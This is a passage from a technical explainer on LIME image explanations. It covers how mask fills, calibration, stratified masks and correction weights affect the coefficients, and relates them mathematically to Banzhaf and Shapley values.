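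The missing tokens explain only part of the difference, because ViT-S was also much less affected than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out pixels. Training also matters. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, it lost most of the bias, although explaining the retrained network doesn't explain the original one.

Filling with the mean colour of the whole data set or with random colours affected ResNet-50 about as much as filling with black, while blurring affected it less. Jain and colleagues did not test the library's default fill, the mean colour of each superpixel, which preserves more of the image than any single colour does.

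In their LIME experiments, they also departed from the library's usual procedure by fitting the surrogate to the logit, the number that the network computes for a class before it converts all the classes' numbers into probabilities. This can make a large difference when the probabilities are all close to 1. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009, but if the other classes' logits stay the same, the logit falls by 2.3, as much as when the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Responses with low range coverage as probabilities may therefore vary considerably as logits.

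Later work qualifies the favourable result for transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a larger vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans and covered patches of the scans with black. The predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible, or when the central patches, where tumours are most likely, stayed uncovered. If LIME used this fill to explain the class "tumour", many responses would be low whichever superpixels were hidden. Filling the patches with the data set's mean colour instead did not reliably reduce the bias across their data sets.

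Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's logits with a linear transformation, fitted so that masked images receive the class of the unmasked original. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME ranked highest after the correction preserved the prediction better on their own. The correction needs m² + m parameters for m classes, which is 6 for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000. LIME also then explains the corrected classifier instead of the original.

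The effect of the fill also depends on the classifier, as Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found with four ImageNet classifiers in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They measured calibration, which is good if, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The table gives each classifier's largest calibration error over all shares of the image hidden, where zero is perfect.

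| Classifier | Type | Black fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | convolutional | 0.377 | 0.071 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.262 | 0.037 |
| SigLIP | image-text model | 0.201 | 0.055 |

Filling the hidden parts of the image with blur instead of black reduced the error by a factor of seven for the vision transformer but made practically no difference for ResNet50. DenseNet121, which is convolutional like ResNet50, benefited about as much as the transformer, so the type of network alone doesn't predict the effect. With black fill, ResNet50's errors were largest when only a little of the image was hidden, while most of the other classifiers' errors grew as more of it was hidden.

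A well-calibrated classifier can give flat responses, but a classifier that stays overconfident on masked images is both poorly calibrated and flat, because its probabilities crowd together near 1. Decker and colleagues divided the logits by a number that depends on the share of the image that is hidden. This reduced the largest calibration error under black fill to 0.03 or less for all four classifiers. LIME's explanations also changed less when the input image changed slightly, although they remained far from constant.

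### Photorealistic fills

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden regions with plausible content, and is meant to remove an object without leaving a conspicuous patch. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) began with a photograph of a band-aid for which LIME failed to rank the band-aid first. They tried eight simple fills, including black, the mean colour of the superpixel or of the image, and several averages of neighbouring or border colours, but none put the band-aid first. Even a fill of a clearly different colour can fail, because the outline of the filled superpixel may reveal what was there.

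The LILI method changes LIME in only two ways: it fills hidden regions with the inpainting model LaMa, and it enlarges each region by a few pixels. Segmentation often leaves a thin edge of an object outside its superpixel, and LaMa can reconstruct the object from that edge. In a picture of three rose hips, LaMa painted the fruits back in when only the exact superpixels were hidden, but replaced the fruits with background when the regions were enlarged. In another example, the classifier's confidence stayed high without the enlargement and fell sharply with a margin of 8 pixels. Without the margin, a photorealistic fill can produce the same flat responses as a mean colour that is too close to the original.

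Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with default LIME and with LIME-G, the 2019 variant that uses an older inpainting model, on ImageNet photographs and the InceptionV3 network. They measured realism by computing the Fréchet inception distance between 10,000 photographs and five masked versions of each. This distance compares the features that InceptionV3 extracts from two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more similar.

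| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean saliency score, best margin (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between runs (1 is complete) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

LILI's masked images were by far the closest to real photographs. The older inpainting model's images were further from real photographs than images filled with mean colours, so a fill generated by a neural network is not necessarily realistic.

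For the saliency score, Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 images to the smallest rectangle around its highest-ranked superpixels and classified the crop. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image, counted as at least 5%, minus the logarithm of the class probability, so a small crop that the network still recognises gets a low (good) score. LILI's advantage of 0.19 over LIME is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. The middle half of LIME's scores spans 1.1, so this gain is modest compared with the variation between images. LILI did best with a margin of 3 pixels, but its mean score was better than LIME's at all four margins they tried.

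Agreement between runs was measured by explaining each of 100 images ten times and comparing the order of the top ten superpixels. Default LIME did slightly better than LILI. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is because inpainting makes the content of one hidden region depend on which others are hidden. If an object covers two superpixels, LaMa may restore the hidden half from the visible half and erase the object only when both are hidden. The score then depends on the combination of hidden regions, even if the classifier would treat them additively.

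LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with about 4 for default LIME. Lindl and colleagues did not measure the spread of the responses, so their results don't show whether the gain in saliency came from more varied scores or from scores that the fill distorted less.

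## Stratified masks and their correction weights

In 2016, eight years before the 2024 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues described a rule that varies the number of visible superpixels from mask to mask. The lime library applies such a rule to text but not to images.

### The rule in the 2016 paper and in the text explainer

Ribeiro and colleagues produce each sample by drawing elements of the original at random, and the number of draws "is also uniformly sampled". If the same element can't be drawn twice, every number of visible superpixels is about equally likely, and the README's picture of samples at all distances from the red cross is accurate. With 50 superpixels, about 12% of the masks would then keep 45 or more, compared with two in a billion if a fair coin flip decided whether to keep each superpixel.

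The paper doesn't specify whether an element can be drawn twice. If it can, even 50 draws from 50 superpixels select only about 32 different superpixels on average, and hardly any mask comes close to the original image.

In the source code of lime, the text explainer removes words instead of hiding superpixels. For each sample, it draws a whole number from 1 to d with equal probability, where d is the number of distinct words in the text. It then picks that many different words and deletes them wherever they occur. The draw is never zero, but the first row of the table is always the complete text. With the default 5,000 samples and a text of 50 distinct words, each number of deletions gets about 100 samples. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the same rule and prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows.

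The text explainer weights its samples by distance alone, using the same formula as for images. Its kernel width is 25 instead of 0.25, but the code also multiplies every distance by 100, so the weights are the same. But they affect text explanations much more, because the text samples cover all distances. The default weights raise the average share of visible words from about one half to about 70%, but hardly change the share of visible superpixels under independent masks. The kernel width therefore matters more for text. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

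### Drawing a new probability for every mask

Rashid and colleagues vary the number of visible superpixels with a small change to the coin tosses. For each mask, their algorithm takes two steps:

1. Draw a number q uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each superpixel visible with probability q, independently of the others.

A mask with q = 0.9 hides about a tenth of the image, and one with q = 0.1 hides about nine tenths. The idea of varying q comes from Owen's 1972 formula for the Shapley value, which also averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The Shapley value is a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a result.

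The authors released the algorithm as a modified version of the LIME library. According to PyPI's *lime stratified* page, it adds one parameter, `use_stratification`, to the function that explains an image. When the parameter is false, the code behaves like the original LIME, so a user can compare independent and stratified masks by changing only this parameter.

#### Why every retained count is equally likely

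Rashid and colleagues state that all retained counts have the same probability but don't prove it. For a given q, the retained count has a binomial distribution, so the probability of keeping exactly m superpixels is C(k, m) qᵐ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᵐ. Since q is uniform, the overall probability is the average of this expression over all values of q:

P(|x| = m) = C(k, m) ∫₀¹ qᵐ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᵐ dq.

The integral is known as the beta integral. Repeated integration by parts gives its value, m!(k − m)!/(k + 1)!. Since C(k, m) = k!/(m!(k − m)!), the factorials of m and k − m cancel:

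P(|x| = m) = k!/(k + 1)! = 1/(k + 1).

The result no longer contains m, so all k + 1 retained counts from 0 to k are equally likely.

This can also be shown without an integral. A computer can decide whether to keep a superpixel by drawing a uniform random number and checking whether it is below q. One mask then uses k + 1 uniform random numbers, q itself and one for each superpixel, and the retained count is the number of values below q. Because all k + 1 numbers come from the same distribution, q is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

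Masks with the same retained count are equally likely too, because qᵐ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᵐ depends only on how many superpixels a mask keeps. The probability of a particular mask x is therefore

1 / ((k + 1) C(k, |x|)).

Drawing the number of superpixels to keep uniformly from 0 to k, then choosing a random set of that size, gives the same distribution. LIME's text explainer uses this procedure, except that it removes at least one word from every sample it draws.

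#### What a set of stratified masks looks like

With 50 superpixels, each possible number of retained superpixels, from 0 to 50, has a probability of 1/51, so 1,000 masks include about 20 for each number. About 118 masks keep at least 45 superpixels, and about 118 keep at most five.

Some of these masks are duplicates. The mask that keeps everything and the mask that hides everything each appear about 20 times. If the classifier always returns the same score for the same image, it needs to score each of these two masks only once, which avoids nearly 40 of the 1,000 calls.

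The superpixels are also no longer independent. Any two are visible together in a third of the masks (∫₀¹ q² dq = 1/3), compared with a quarter under fair coins. If one superpixel is visible, q is probably high, so any other superpixel is visible with probability 2/3.

### Fixed quotas

Stratified sampling normally has a stricter meaning in survey statistics, where the researcher divides a population into groups, called strata, and fixes in advance how many members to draw from each. For example, a survey might interview exactly 100 people in every region.

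A stratum contains all masks that retain the same number of superpixels. The algorithm of Rashid and colleagues makes the strata equally likely but doesn't fix how many masks it draws from each. With 1,000 masks and 50 superpixels, each stratum gets 19.6 masks on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so one stratum may get 12 masks and another 27. With 200 superpixels, the average is only five, and about one of the 201 strata gets no masks.

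Equal quotas would remove this variation. The program would draw the same number of random sets for each retained count from 0 to k. This is easy to implement but makes little difference when each stratum gets 20 masks anyway.

#### Quotas in proportion to size

Surveys often use proportional quotas, which give each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. The sample then needs no correction, and the estimate of an average is at least as precise as with simple random sampling, because the mix of strata no longer varies by chance.

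For masks, proportional quotas would defeat the purpose of stratifying, because they would cover roughly the same range of retained counts as fair coins. With 50 superpixels, the middle stratum contains 11.2% of all masks and would get 112 of 1,000 samples. The stratum that keeps 40 superpixels would get 0.009 of a sample. After rounding, only the strata that keep 14 to 36 superpixels would get any samples.

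Quotas can also depend on how much the responses vary. For estimating an average, the most precise allocation makes each quota proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its responses. But the stratum of masks that keep 25 superpixels is about 12,000 times as large as the stratum of masks that keep 40, so the smaller stratum would get more masks only if its standard deviation were over 12,000 times as large.

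#### One regression per stratum

Rashid and colleagues also mention fitting a separate linear model in every stratum and averaging the coefficients, an approach they take from a 1962 paper by Konijn on regression in sample surveys. This approach could show whether a superpixel matters more when most of the image is visible than when most of it is hidden. They chose not to use it because it requires more changes to LIME's code.

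It would also require many more masks. Within a stratum, all masks keep the same number of superpixels, so lowering the intercept can exactly offset a constant added to every coefficient. The regression can therefore determine only the differences between coefficients, unless it leaves out the intercept, as the published formula does. Either way, it needs at least k different masks in each stratum. For 50 superpixels, the 49 strata between the two extremes need at least 2,450 masks in total, and for 200 superpixels the minimum is 39,800. The two extreme strata contain only one mask each, which is too few to fit a regression.

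The approach also does not specify how to average the coefficients. Giving every stratum the same weight makes nearly complete images count as much as half-hidden ones. Weighting the strata by their size again gives the rare ones almost no influence, and the correction weights in the next part have the same effect.

### The correction weight

Stratified masks contain far more nearly complete and nearly empty images than independent masks do. Rashid and colleagues regard this as a possible source of bias and introduce an adjustment factor to remove it. This correction weight is the probability of a stratum under independent masks divided by its probability under stratified masks:

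c(m) = (C(k, m)/2ᵏ) / (1/(k + 1)) = (k + 1) C(k, m)/2ᵏ.

If stratified sampling produces a given number of retained superpixels ten times as often as fair coin flips would, each mask with that number gets a correction weight of 1/10. The algorithm multiplies each mask's distance weight by this correction weight, c(|x|), and fits the regression as before.

The values for 50 superpixels are below. The weights are symmetrical, so a mask that keeps 10 superpixels has the same correction weight as one that keeps 40.

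| Retained count | Share of independent masks | Share of stratified masks | Correction weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.2% | 2.0% | 5.7 |
| 30 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 2.1 |
| 35 | 0.20% | 2.0% | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.0009% | 2.0% | 0.0005 |
| 45 | 0.0000002% | 2.0% | 0.0000001 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴% | 2.0% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Only masks that keep between 19 and 31 superpixels have a correction weight above 1. The distance weight can offset little of this correction. From 25 to 50 retained superpixels, it rises only from 0.50 to 1, while the correction weight falls by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

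The average correction weight over all stratified masks is exactly 1, because the binomial probabilities add up to 1. The total weight in the regression therefore stays about the same as with independent masks, so a user who keeps the library's ridge penalty doesn't need to rescale it.

### Why the corrected regression has the same targets

The target coefficients are the values that the regression would reach with unlimited masks. With the correction weights, stratified masks give exactly the same target coefficients as independent masks for any classifier.

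In the three-superpixel example, independent sampling gives each of the eight masks a probability of 1/8. Stratified sampling gives each possible number of retained superpixels a probability of 1/4, split equally among the masks that retain that number.

| Retained count | Number of masks | Probability of each, stratified | Correction weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
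| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 3/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 3/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Each mask's probability times its correction weight is 1/8, so on average each mask counts as much as it would with fair coin flips.

The general proof follows the same steps. The coefficients are β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWY, and dividing both XᵀWX and XᵀWY by n doesn't change them. Every entry of the two is then an average over the masks of w(x)g(x), where w is the distance weight and g is a quantity that depends on the mask, such as xᵢxⱼ or xᵢ times the response. As the number of masks grows, each average approaches its expected value. For independent masks, this is

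Σₓ (1/2ᵏ) w(x) g(x),

summed over all 2ᵏ masks. For stratified masks with the correction weight, it is

Σₓ [1/((k + 1) C(k, |x|))] · [(k + 1) C(k, |x|)/2ᵏ] · w(x) g(x).

The factors k + 1 and C(k, |x|) cancel, which leaves the same sum as for independent masks. Every entry therefore has the same limit under both schemes, and so do the coefficients. Any other distribution that gives every mask a positive probability would also work, as long as the weights are the ratio of the two probabilities. Tan and colleagues used this principle in reverse when they moved the kernel from the weights into the distribution of the masks.

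#### In what sense the correction is unbiased

Rashid and colleagues call their method unbiased without giving a proof. The averages in the regression are exactly unbiased, because their expected values equal those of independent masks for any number of masks.

The correction is only approximately right for the coefficients. The regression inverts one table of averages and multiplies the result by another, and the expected value of such a quotient generally isn't the quotient of the expected values. The resulting bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it does with independent masks. It is zero if the score is additive, because the surrogate then fits every response exactly.

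The coefficients are also unbiased only relative to the target coefficients of independent masks. If those targets describe the classifier poorly, the corrected regression still approaches them.

If a program also applies the correction to the unmasked image in the first row of the table, that row's weight falls from 1 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 50 superpixels, and the row then has almost no influence.

### How many masks the correction leaves

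Unequal weights make a set of masks less informative. In the extreme case, one of 1,000 masks has a weight of 1 and the others have almost none, so the regression in effect uses a single response. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted masks that would give as much information. Rashid and colleagues don't calculate it, so the result below is derived here from their formula.

Suppose that n independent values all have variance s². Their weighted average has variance s² Σcᵢ²/(Σcᵢ)², and an equally weighted average of N values has variance s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

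N = (Σcᵢ)²/Σcᵢ².

For stratified masks, the average correction weight is 1, so N is approximately n divided by the average of c². Each retained count has probability 1/(k + 1), which makes this average

Σₘ (1/(k + 1)) · ((k + 1) C(k, m)/2ᵏ)² = (k + 1) Σₘ C(k, m)²/4ᵏ.

The sum of the squares C(k, m)² equals C(2k, k), the number of ways to choose k objects out of 2k. To see this, split the 2k objects into two halves and take m from one half and k − m from the other. Stirling's approximation for factorials then gives C(2k, k) ≈ 4ᵏ/√(πk), and the result is

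N ≈ n√(πk)/(k + 1).

The effective sample size falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so a finer segmentation loses more of the masks.

| Superpixels | Effective sample size of 1,000 stratified masks | Stratified masks equivalent to 1,000 independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 516 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 246 | 4,100 |
| 84 | 191 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 176 | 5,700 |
| 200 | 125 | 8,000 |

These figures leave out the distance weights, which have little effect. With 50 superpixels, the library's default weights lower the effective sample size from 246 to about 240. Fixed quotas wouldn't help, because the correction weights would stay the same.

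If the responses scatter about equally around the surrogate at every retained count, the standard errors of the coefficients grow with the square root of the loss. With 50 superpixels, they are about twice as large as with 1,000 independent masks, and with 200 superpixels, about 2.8 times as large. Under this assumption, the corrected regression should increase the variance of explanations, although *LIME Stratified Sampling*, the project's page, describes the method as reducing it.

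With 200 superpixels, the effective sample size of 125 is smaller than the number of coefficients, 201. The regression still has a solution because all 1,000 masks have a positive weight, but it fits mainly the few masks with large weights. This makes R² misleading. For responses that are pure noise, the average R² with 1,000 independent masks is about 0.05 for 50 superpixels and 0.20 for 200. With corrected stratified masks and no ridge penalty, it is roughly 0.2 for 50 superpixels and more than 0.9 for 200.

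The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A user can calculate it in one line of code before running the classifier, because the weights depend only on the masks.

#### The rare masks hardly count

Stratified masks are meant to supply the nearly complete and nearly empty images that fair coins almost never produce, but the correction removes nearly all of these images' influence. With 50 superpixels, about 216 of 1,000 stratified masks keep at least 40. Together they have only about 0.001% of the total correction weight, so deleting their rows from the table would leave the coefficients practically unchanged. About 294 other masks keep between 18 and 32 superpixels and have about 97% of the weight, which is also the share of independent masks that fall in this range.

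For the classifier that needs at least 70 of 100 superpixels, stratified masks raise the range coverage from 0 to 0.95. But range coverage counts every response equally. About 307 of 1,000 stratified masks keep enough superpixels to meet the threshold, and together they have only about 0.004% of the correction weight.

The target coefficients can also be worked out directly. A superpixel changes this classifier's score only if exactly 69 of the other 99 are visible, so without distance weights its target coefficient is

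0.9 · C(99, 69)/2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00003.

Stratified masks estimate the coefficients more precisely here than random masks that almost never succeed, because the responses vary only where the correction weights are tiny, which violates the assumption of equal scatter. However, the coefficients are still only 0.00003, while the score changes by 0.9.

The correction weights weaken one of the arguments for stratified masks. Rashid and colleagues expect independent and stratified masks to lead to the same explanation if the best-fitting coefficients are the same in every stratum. If the coefficients differ between strata, they recommend a weighted regression on stratified masks, because independent masks undersample the tails and so miss these differences. But the correction gives every stratum the same influence that it has with independent masks, so a difference that appears only when 40 or more of 50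 superpixels are visible has almost no effect on the corrected coefficients.

In their ImageNet experiments, Rashid and colleagues nevertheless found that stratified masks gave more varied coefficients than independent masks. They also mention, but didn't test, a version that gives all strata the same weight. Leaving out the correction would have a similar effect. Only the distance weights would then reduce the influence of any of the 1,000 masks, but the target coefficients would change.

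## What the coefficients measure under each mask distribution

If a classifier's score is additive, every mask distribution gives the same coefficients, because the surrogate fits every response exactly. For most other scores, the coefficients are averages, and the mask distribution determines what they average over.

### Two cases from survey statistics

Rashid and colleagues recommend a weighted regression on stratified masks only if the coefficients differ between strata, which they call case B. In case A, the coefficients are the same in every stratum.

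Case A follows from the equations for β. Each entry of XᵀWX and XᵀWY is a sum over masks, so it is also a sum over strata. If the same coefficients and intercept solve the equations within every stratum, they also solve them for any mixture of strata. A classifier that needs 70 of 100 superpixels gives every mask in a stratum the same score, so no superpixel affects the score more than another within a stratum. But the score jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 between two strata, so the coefficients depend on how often masks near the jump occur.

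For case B, Rashid and colleagues cite a 1983 article on survey weights. DuMouchel and Duncan are more cautious in its 1981 conference version, *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*. If a linear model holds throughout the population, they prefer the unweighted regression because it is unbiased and more precise. If the coefficients vary by stratum, neither regression generally estimates their average, so this variation is not a general reason to use weights. Weights are appropriate for estimating what they call the census coefficient, which is obtained by fitting one line to the entire population.

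For LIME, the census coefficient is the result of fitting the surrogate to all 2ᵏ masks, and the correction weights recover it from stratified masks. In a survey, the population exists before the researcher draws a sample, but no such population of masked photographs exists. Counting all 2ᵏ masks equally is therefore a choice, and coefficients fitted to stratified masks without correction weights are biased only relative to that choice.

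DuMouchel and Duncan also propose a test that compares the weighted and unweighted coefficients. A clear difference means that the linear model is missing something, such as an interaction between two variables. A LIME user could apply the test by fitting the surrogate twice to the same stratified masks, with and without the correction. It would miss some interactions, because they lead to the same coefficients either way.

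### Independent masks and the Banzhaf value

With independent masks and no distance weights, the entries of a mask are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/4. The target coefficient of superpixel i is therefore 4cᵢ, where cᵢ is the covariance of its mask entry with the score. This equals the mean score with the superpixel visible minus the mean score with it hidden. Every combination of the other superpixels is equally common in both groups, so the coefficient is the average change in the score when superpixel i becomes visible:

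βᵢ = average of f(x with i visible) − f(x with i hidden), over all 2ᵏ⁻¹ settings of the others.

In game theory, this average is called the Banzhaf value. It began as a measure of a voter's power, the probability that a random coalition of the other voters turns from losing to winning when that voter joins. In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), Hammer and Holzman proved that the Banzhaf value gives the coefficients of the best linear fit to any function whose inputs are zeros and ones.

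A function of the mask can be written as a sum of products of the mask's entries. A product of s entries adds 1/2ˢ⁻¹ times its own coefficient to the LIME coefficient of each of those entries. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same rule for a program that detects a shape spread over several superpixels, and five LIME runs on a handwritten digit agreed with it closely. They note that the LIME coefficient halves even if only a tiny part of the shape crosses into a second superpixel.

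Hammer and Holzman also prove that a superpixel that never affects the score receives a coefficient of zero. The converse is false. In their example,

f(x) = 8 − x₁ + 5x₂ − x₁x₅ + 4x₃x₅ − 6x₂x₄x₅ + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄,

the fifth entry appears in three products, but its coefficient is −1/2 + 4/2 − 6/4 = 0. Its effects are positive for some masks and negative for others, and they cancel on average. A region that is white on a heatmap may therefore matter a great deal in particular masked images.

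#### Adding the distance weights

Garreau and Mardaoui derive the target coefficients with distance weights as well. Let αₚ be the expected value of w(x) · x₁ · … · xₚ over independent masks, so that α₀ is simply the average weight. The target is

βᵢ = (1/κ) [σ₁ E(wf) + σ₂ E(w xᵢ f) + σ₃ Σⱼ E(w xⱼ f)], summed over j ≠ i,

where E is the average over all masks and

κ = (k − 1)α₀α₂ − kα₁² + α₀α₁
σ₁ = −α₁
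σ₂ = [(k − 2)α₀α₂ − (k − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁] / (α₁ − α₂)
σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂).

The formula depends on the score only through the three averages, so the explanation of a sum of two scores is the sum of their explanations. As the kernel widens, κ approaches 1/4 and the three σ terms approach −1/2, 1 and 0. The formula then becomes twice the difference between the mean score with superpixel i visible and the overall mean, which is again the Banzhaf value.

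They also prove that LIME's coefficients converge to this target, but their guarantee holds only for a number of masks proportional to k⁷e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound is useless for choosing how many masks to use.

### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages the same changes in the score but weights them differently. If all the superpixels start hidden and appear one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of a superpixel is the average change in the score when it appears. It is equally likely to appear at any point in the order, so the number of superpixels already visible is uniformly distributed from 0 to k − 1. With the Banzhaf value, that number is nearly always close to k/2.

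When image segments are revealed one at a time, in any order, the changes in the model's output add up to the difference between its outputs for the complete image and the fully hidden one. Shapley values average these changes over all orders, so they add up to the same difference, but Banzhaf values generally don't.

KernelSHAP, a method in the widely used SHAP library, obtains Shapley values from a linear regression much like LIME's. As Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe it, the regression gives a mask with m visible superpixels the weight

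1 / (C(k, m) · m · (k − m)), for m from 1 to k − 1.

The formula would divide by zero at m = 0 and m = k, so KernelSHAP forces the surrogate to match the scores of the fully hidden and complete images exactly. When all masks are included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

Both ingredients are necessary. Hammer and Holzman find that a fit that matches the two extreme images but weights all other masks equally can give a nonzero coefficient to an entry that has no effect. This happens because the fit adds the same amount to every Banzhaf value to make the sum right, whether or not the superpixel matters.

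Other weights lead to other averages. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) shows that every linear rule for dividing a score among players is the solution of some least-squares problem. The paper's printed weight for the Shapley value, C(k − 2, m − 1), is the reciprocal of the correct one, so code needs 1/C(k − 2, m − 1) instead.

Rashid and colleagues use the Shapley value to motivate stratified masks. They show that the binomial probability of a retained count is inversely proportional to the Shapley weight of a single mask with that count. Independent sampling therefore concentrates on the counts whose masks have the least Shapley weight. But the corrected regression has the same targets as ordinary LIME, so it doesn't estimate Shapley values.

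### Stratified masks without the correction

Without the correction weights, every stratum counts equally. The target coefficients then follow from the covariances of the mask entries.

Each entry still has variance 1/4. Two superpixels are visible together in a third of the stratified masks, so their entries have covariance 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and correlation 1/3. Leaving out the distance weights, least squares requires for every superpixel that

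βᵢ/6 + (β₁ + … + βₖ)/12 = cᵢ.

Adding up these k equations shows that the coefficients sum to 12(c₁ + … + cₖ)/(k + 2). Putting this sum back into the equation gives

βᵢ = 6 [cᵢ − (c₁ + … + cₖ)/(k + 2)].

The subtraction is necessary because when one superpixel is visible, others are more likely to be visible too. A patch of sky has a positive covariance with the score only because the bird is more often visible when the sky is.

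To see what this target averages, take a score that is 1 if s particular superpixels are all visible and 0 otherwise. A stratified mask keeps all of them with probability ∫₀¹ qˢ dq = 1/(s + 1). Each of the s superpixels then has covariance 1/(2(s + 1)) with the score, and every other superpixel has covariance s/(2(s + 1)(s + 2)). In the formula for βᵢ, the subtracted term also equals s/(2(s + 1)(s + 2)), whatever the value of k. The irrelevant superpixels therefore receive exactly zero, and each of the s relevant ones receives

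6 / ((s + 1)(s + 2)).

This equals ∫₀¹ 6q(1 − q) qˢ⁻¹ dq. Here qˢ⁻¹ is the probability that the other s − 1 necessary superpixels are visible, which is the average change in the score when the last one appears. Any score is a sum of such products, so uncorrected stratified masks always average the change in the score over all q, with weight 6q(1 − q). The Shapley value gives every q the same weight, and the Banzhaf value uses only q = 1/2.

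The factor q(1 − q) is the variance of a mask entry when each superpixel stays visible with probability q. In least squares, masks that hide about half the superpixels give the most information about each coefficient, and masks that hide almost all or almost none give little. KernelSHAP's weight for a mask with m of k superpixels visible divides by m(k − m), which cancels this difference.

The table shows how much each of the three averages, for 50 superpixels, depends on the change in the score when a superpixel is added to a given number of visible ones.

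| Already visible | Banzhaf | Shapley | Uncorrected stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 39 | 0.0015% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 44 | 0.0000003% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 49 | 2 × 10⁻¹³% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last row shows the effect of hiding one superpixel in an otherwise complete image. None of the three averages gives this effect much weight, although this change stays closest to the original image.

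### An object made of ten superpixels

Suppose an image contains an object that covers ten superpixels, and the classifier returns 1 if all ten are visible and 0 otherwise. The table gives the coefficient of each necessary superpixel for this object and for smaller ones. The other superpixels are background, and their coefficients are zero in every case.

| Superpixels needed | Banzhaf | Shapley | Uncorrected stratified |
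|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The score falls from 1 to 0 when the ten-superpixel object disappears. The coefficients add up to this full drop of 1 only with the Shapley value. They add up to 0.02 with the Banzhaf value and 0.45 with uncorrected stratified masks.

The three averages agree for objects of one or two superpixels, and more generally for any score that contains no products of more than two entries, because the average change is then linear in q and all three averages are centred on q = 1/2. One example is the network that recognises a bird from either its head or its body. Both parts receive 0.45 under all three averages, so comparing corrected with uncorrected coefficients would not reveal the interaction between them.

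For larger objects, the choice can change which region ranks highest. Suppose the score is 0.8 if all ten superpixels of a bird are visible, plus 0.1 if both superpixels of a branch are visible. The branch's superpixels receive 0.05 each under all three averages. The bird's superpixels each receive 0.0016 with the Banzhaf value, 0.036 with uncorrected stratified masks and 0.08 with the Shapley value. The branch therefore outranks the bird in two of the three heatmaps, although hiding the bird lowers the score eight times as much as hiding the branch.

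None of the three averages can show whether the classifier needs all ten superpixels or any one of them is enough. A classifier that returns 1 whenever at least one of the ten is visible gives each superpixel the same coefficient as a classifier that returns 1 only when all ten are visible, because all three averages treat hidden and visible superpixels symmetrically.

The library's distance weights break this symmetry. For the ten-superpixel object in an image with 50 superpixels, they raise the difference between object and background from 0.002 to only about 0.0025 with independent masks, but from 0.045 to about 0.085 with uncorrected stratified masks. The increase is larger with stratified masks because they include many nearly complete images, which the weights can make more influential.

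#### How precisely a thousand masks estimate these coefficients

An independent mask keeps all ten superpixels with probability 1/1,024, so a run of 1,000 masks contains about one image in which the classifier recognises the object. In about 38% of runs, the only such image is the unmasked one in the first row. A stratified mask keeps all ten with probability 1/11, so a run of the same size contains about 91 such images.

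With 50 superpixels and equal weights, independent masks give an object superpixel a coefficient of about 0.002 with a standard error just as large, so the object's superpixels are mixed in with the background. Uncorrected stratified masks give an object superpixel a coefficient of 0.045 with a standard error of about 0.011, and a background superpixel's standard error is about 0.015, so the object's superpixels usually stand out.

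The correction removes this advantage. The run still contains 91 images that show the object, but nearly all of them have tiny weights, and the target falls back to 0.002. For this object, the variance of the corrected coefficients is about 2.5 times as large as with ordinary independent masks.

Stratified masks give less precise coefficients than independent masks if the score is additive and each response also contains random noise of constant variance s², for example from a fill that a generative model draws at random. With n masks, the variance of a coefficient is about 4s²/n for independent masks and 6s²/n for uncorrected stratified masks. Both estimate the same coefficients, so it takes about 1,500 stratified masks to match the precision of 1,000 independent ones. Stratified masks are less precise because they create a correlation of 1/3 between superpixels, which makes the superpixels'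 effects harder to separate.

### Which retained counts Shapley estimators sample

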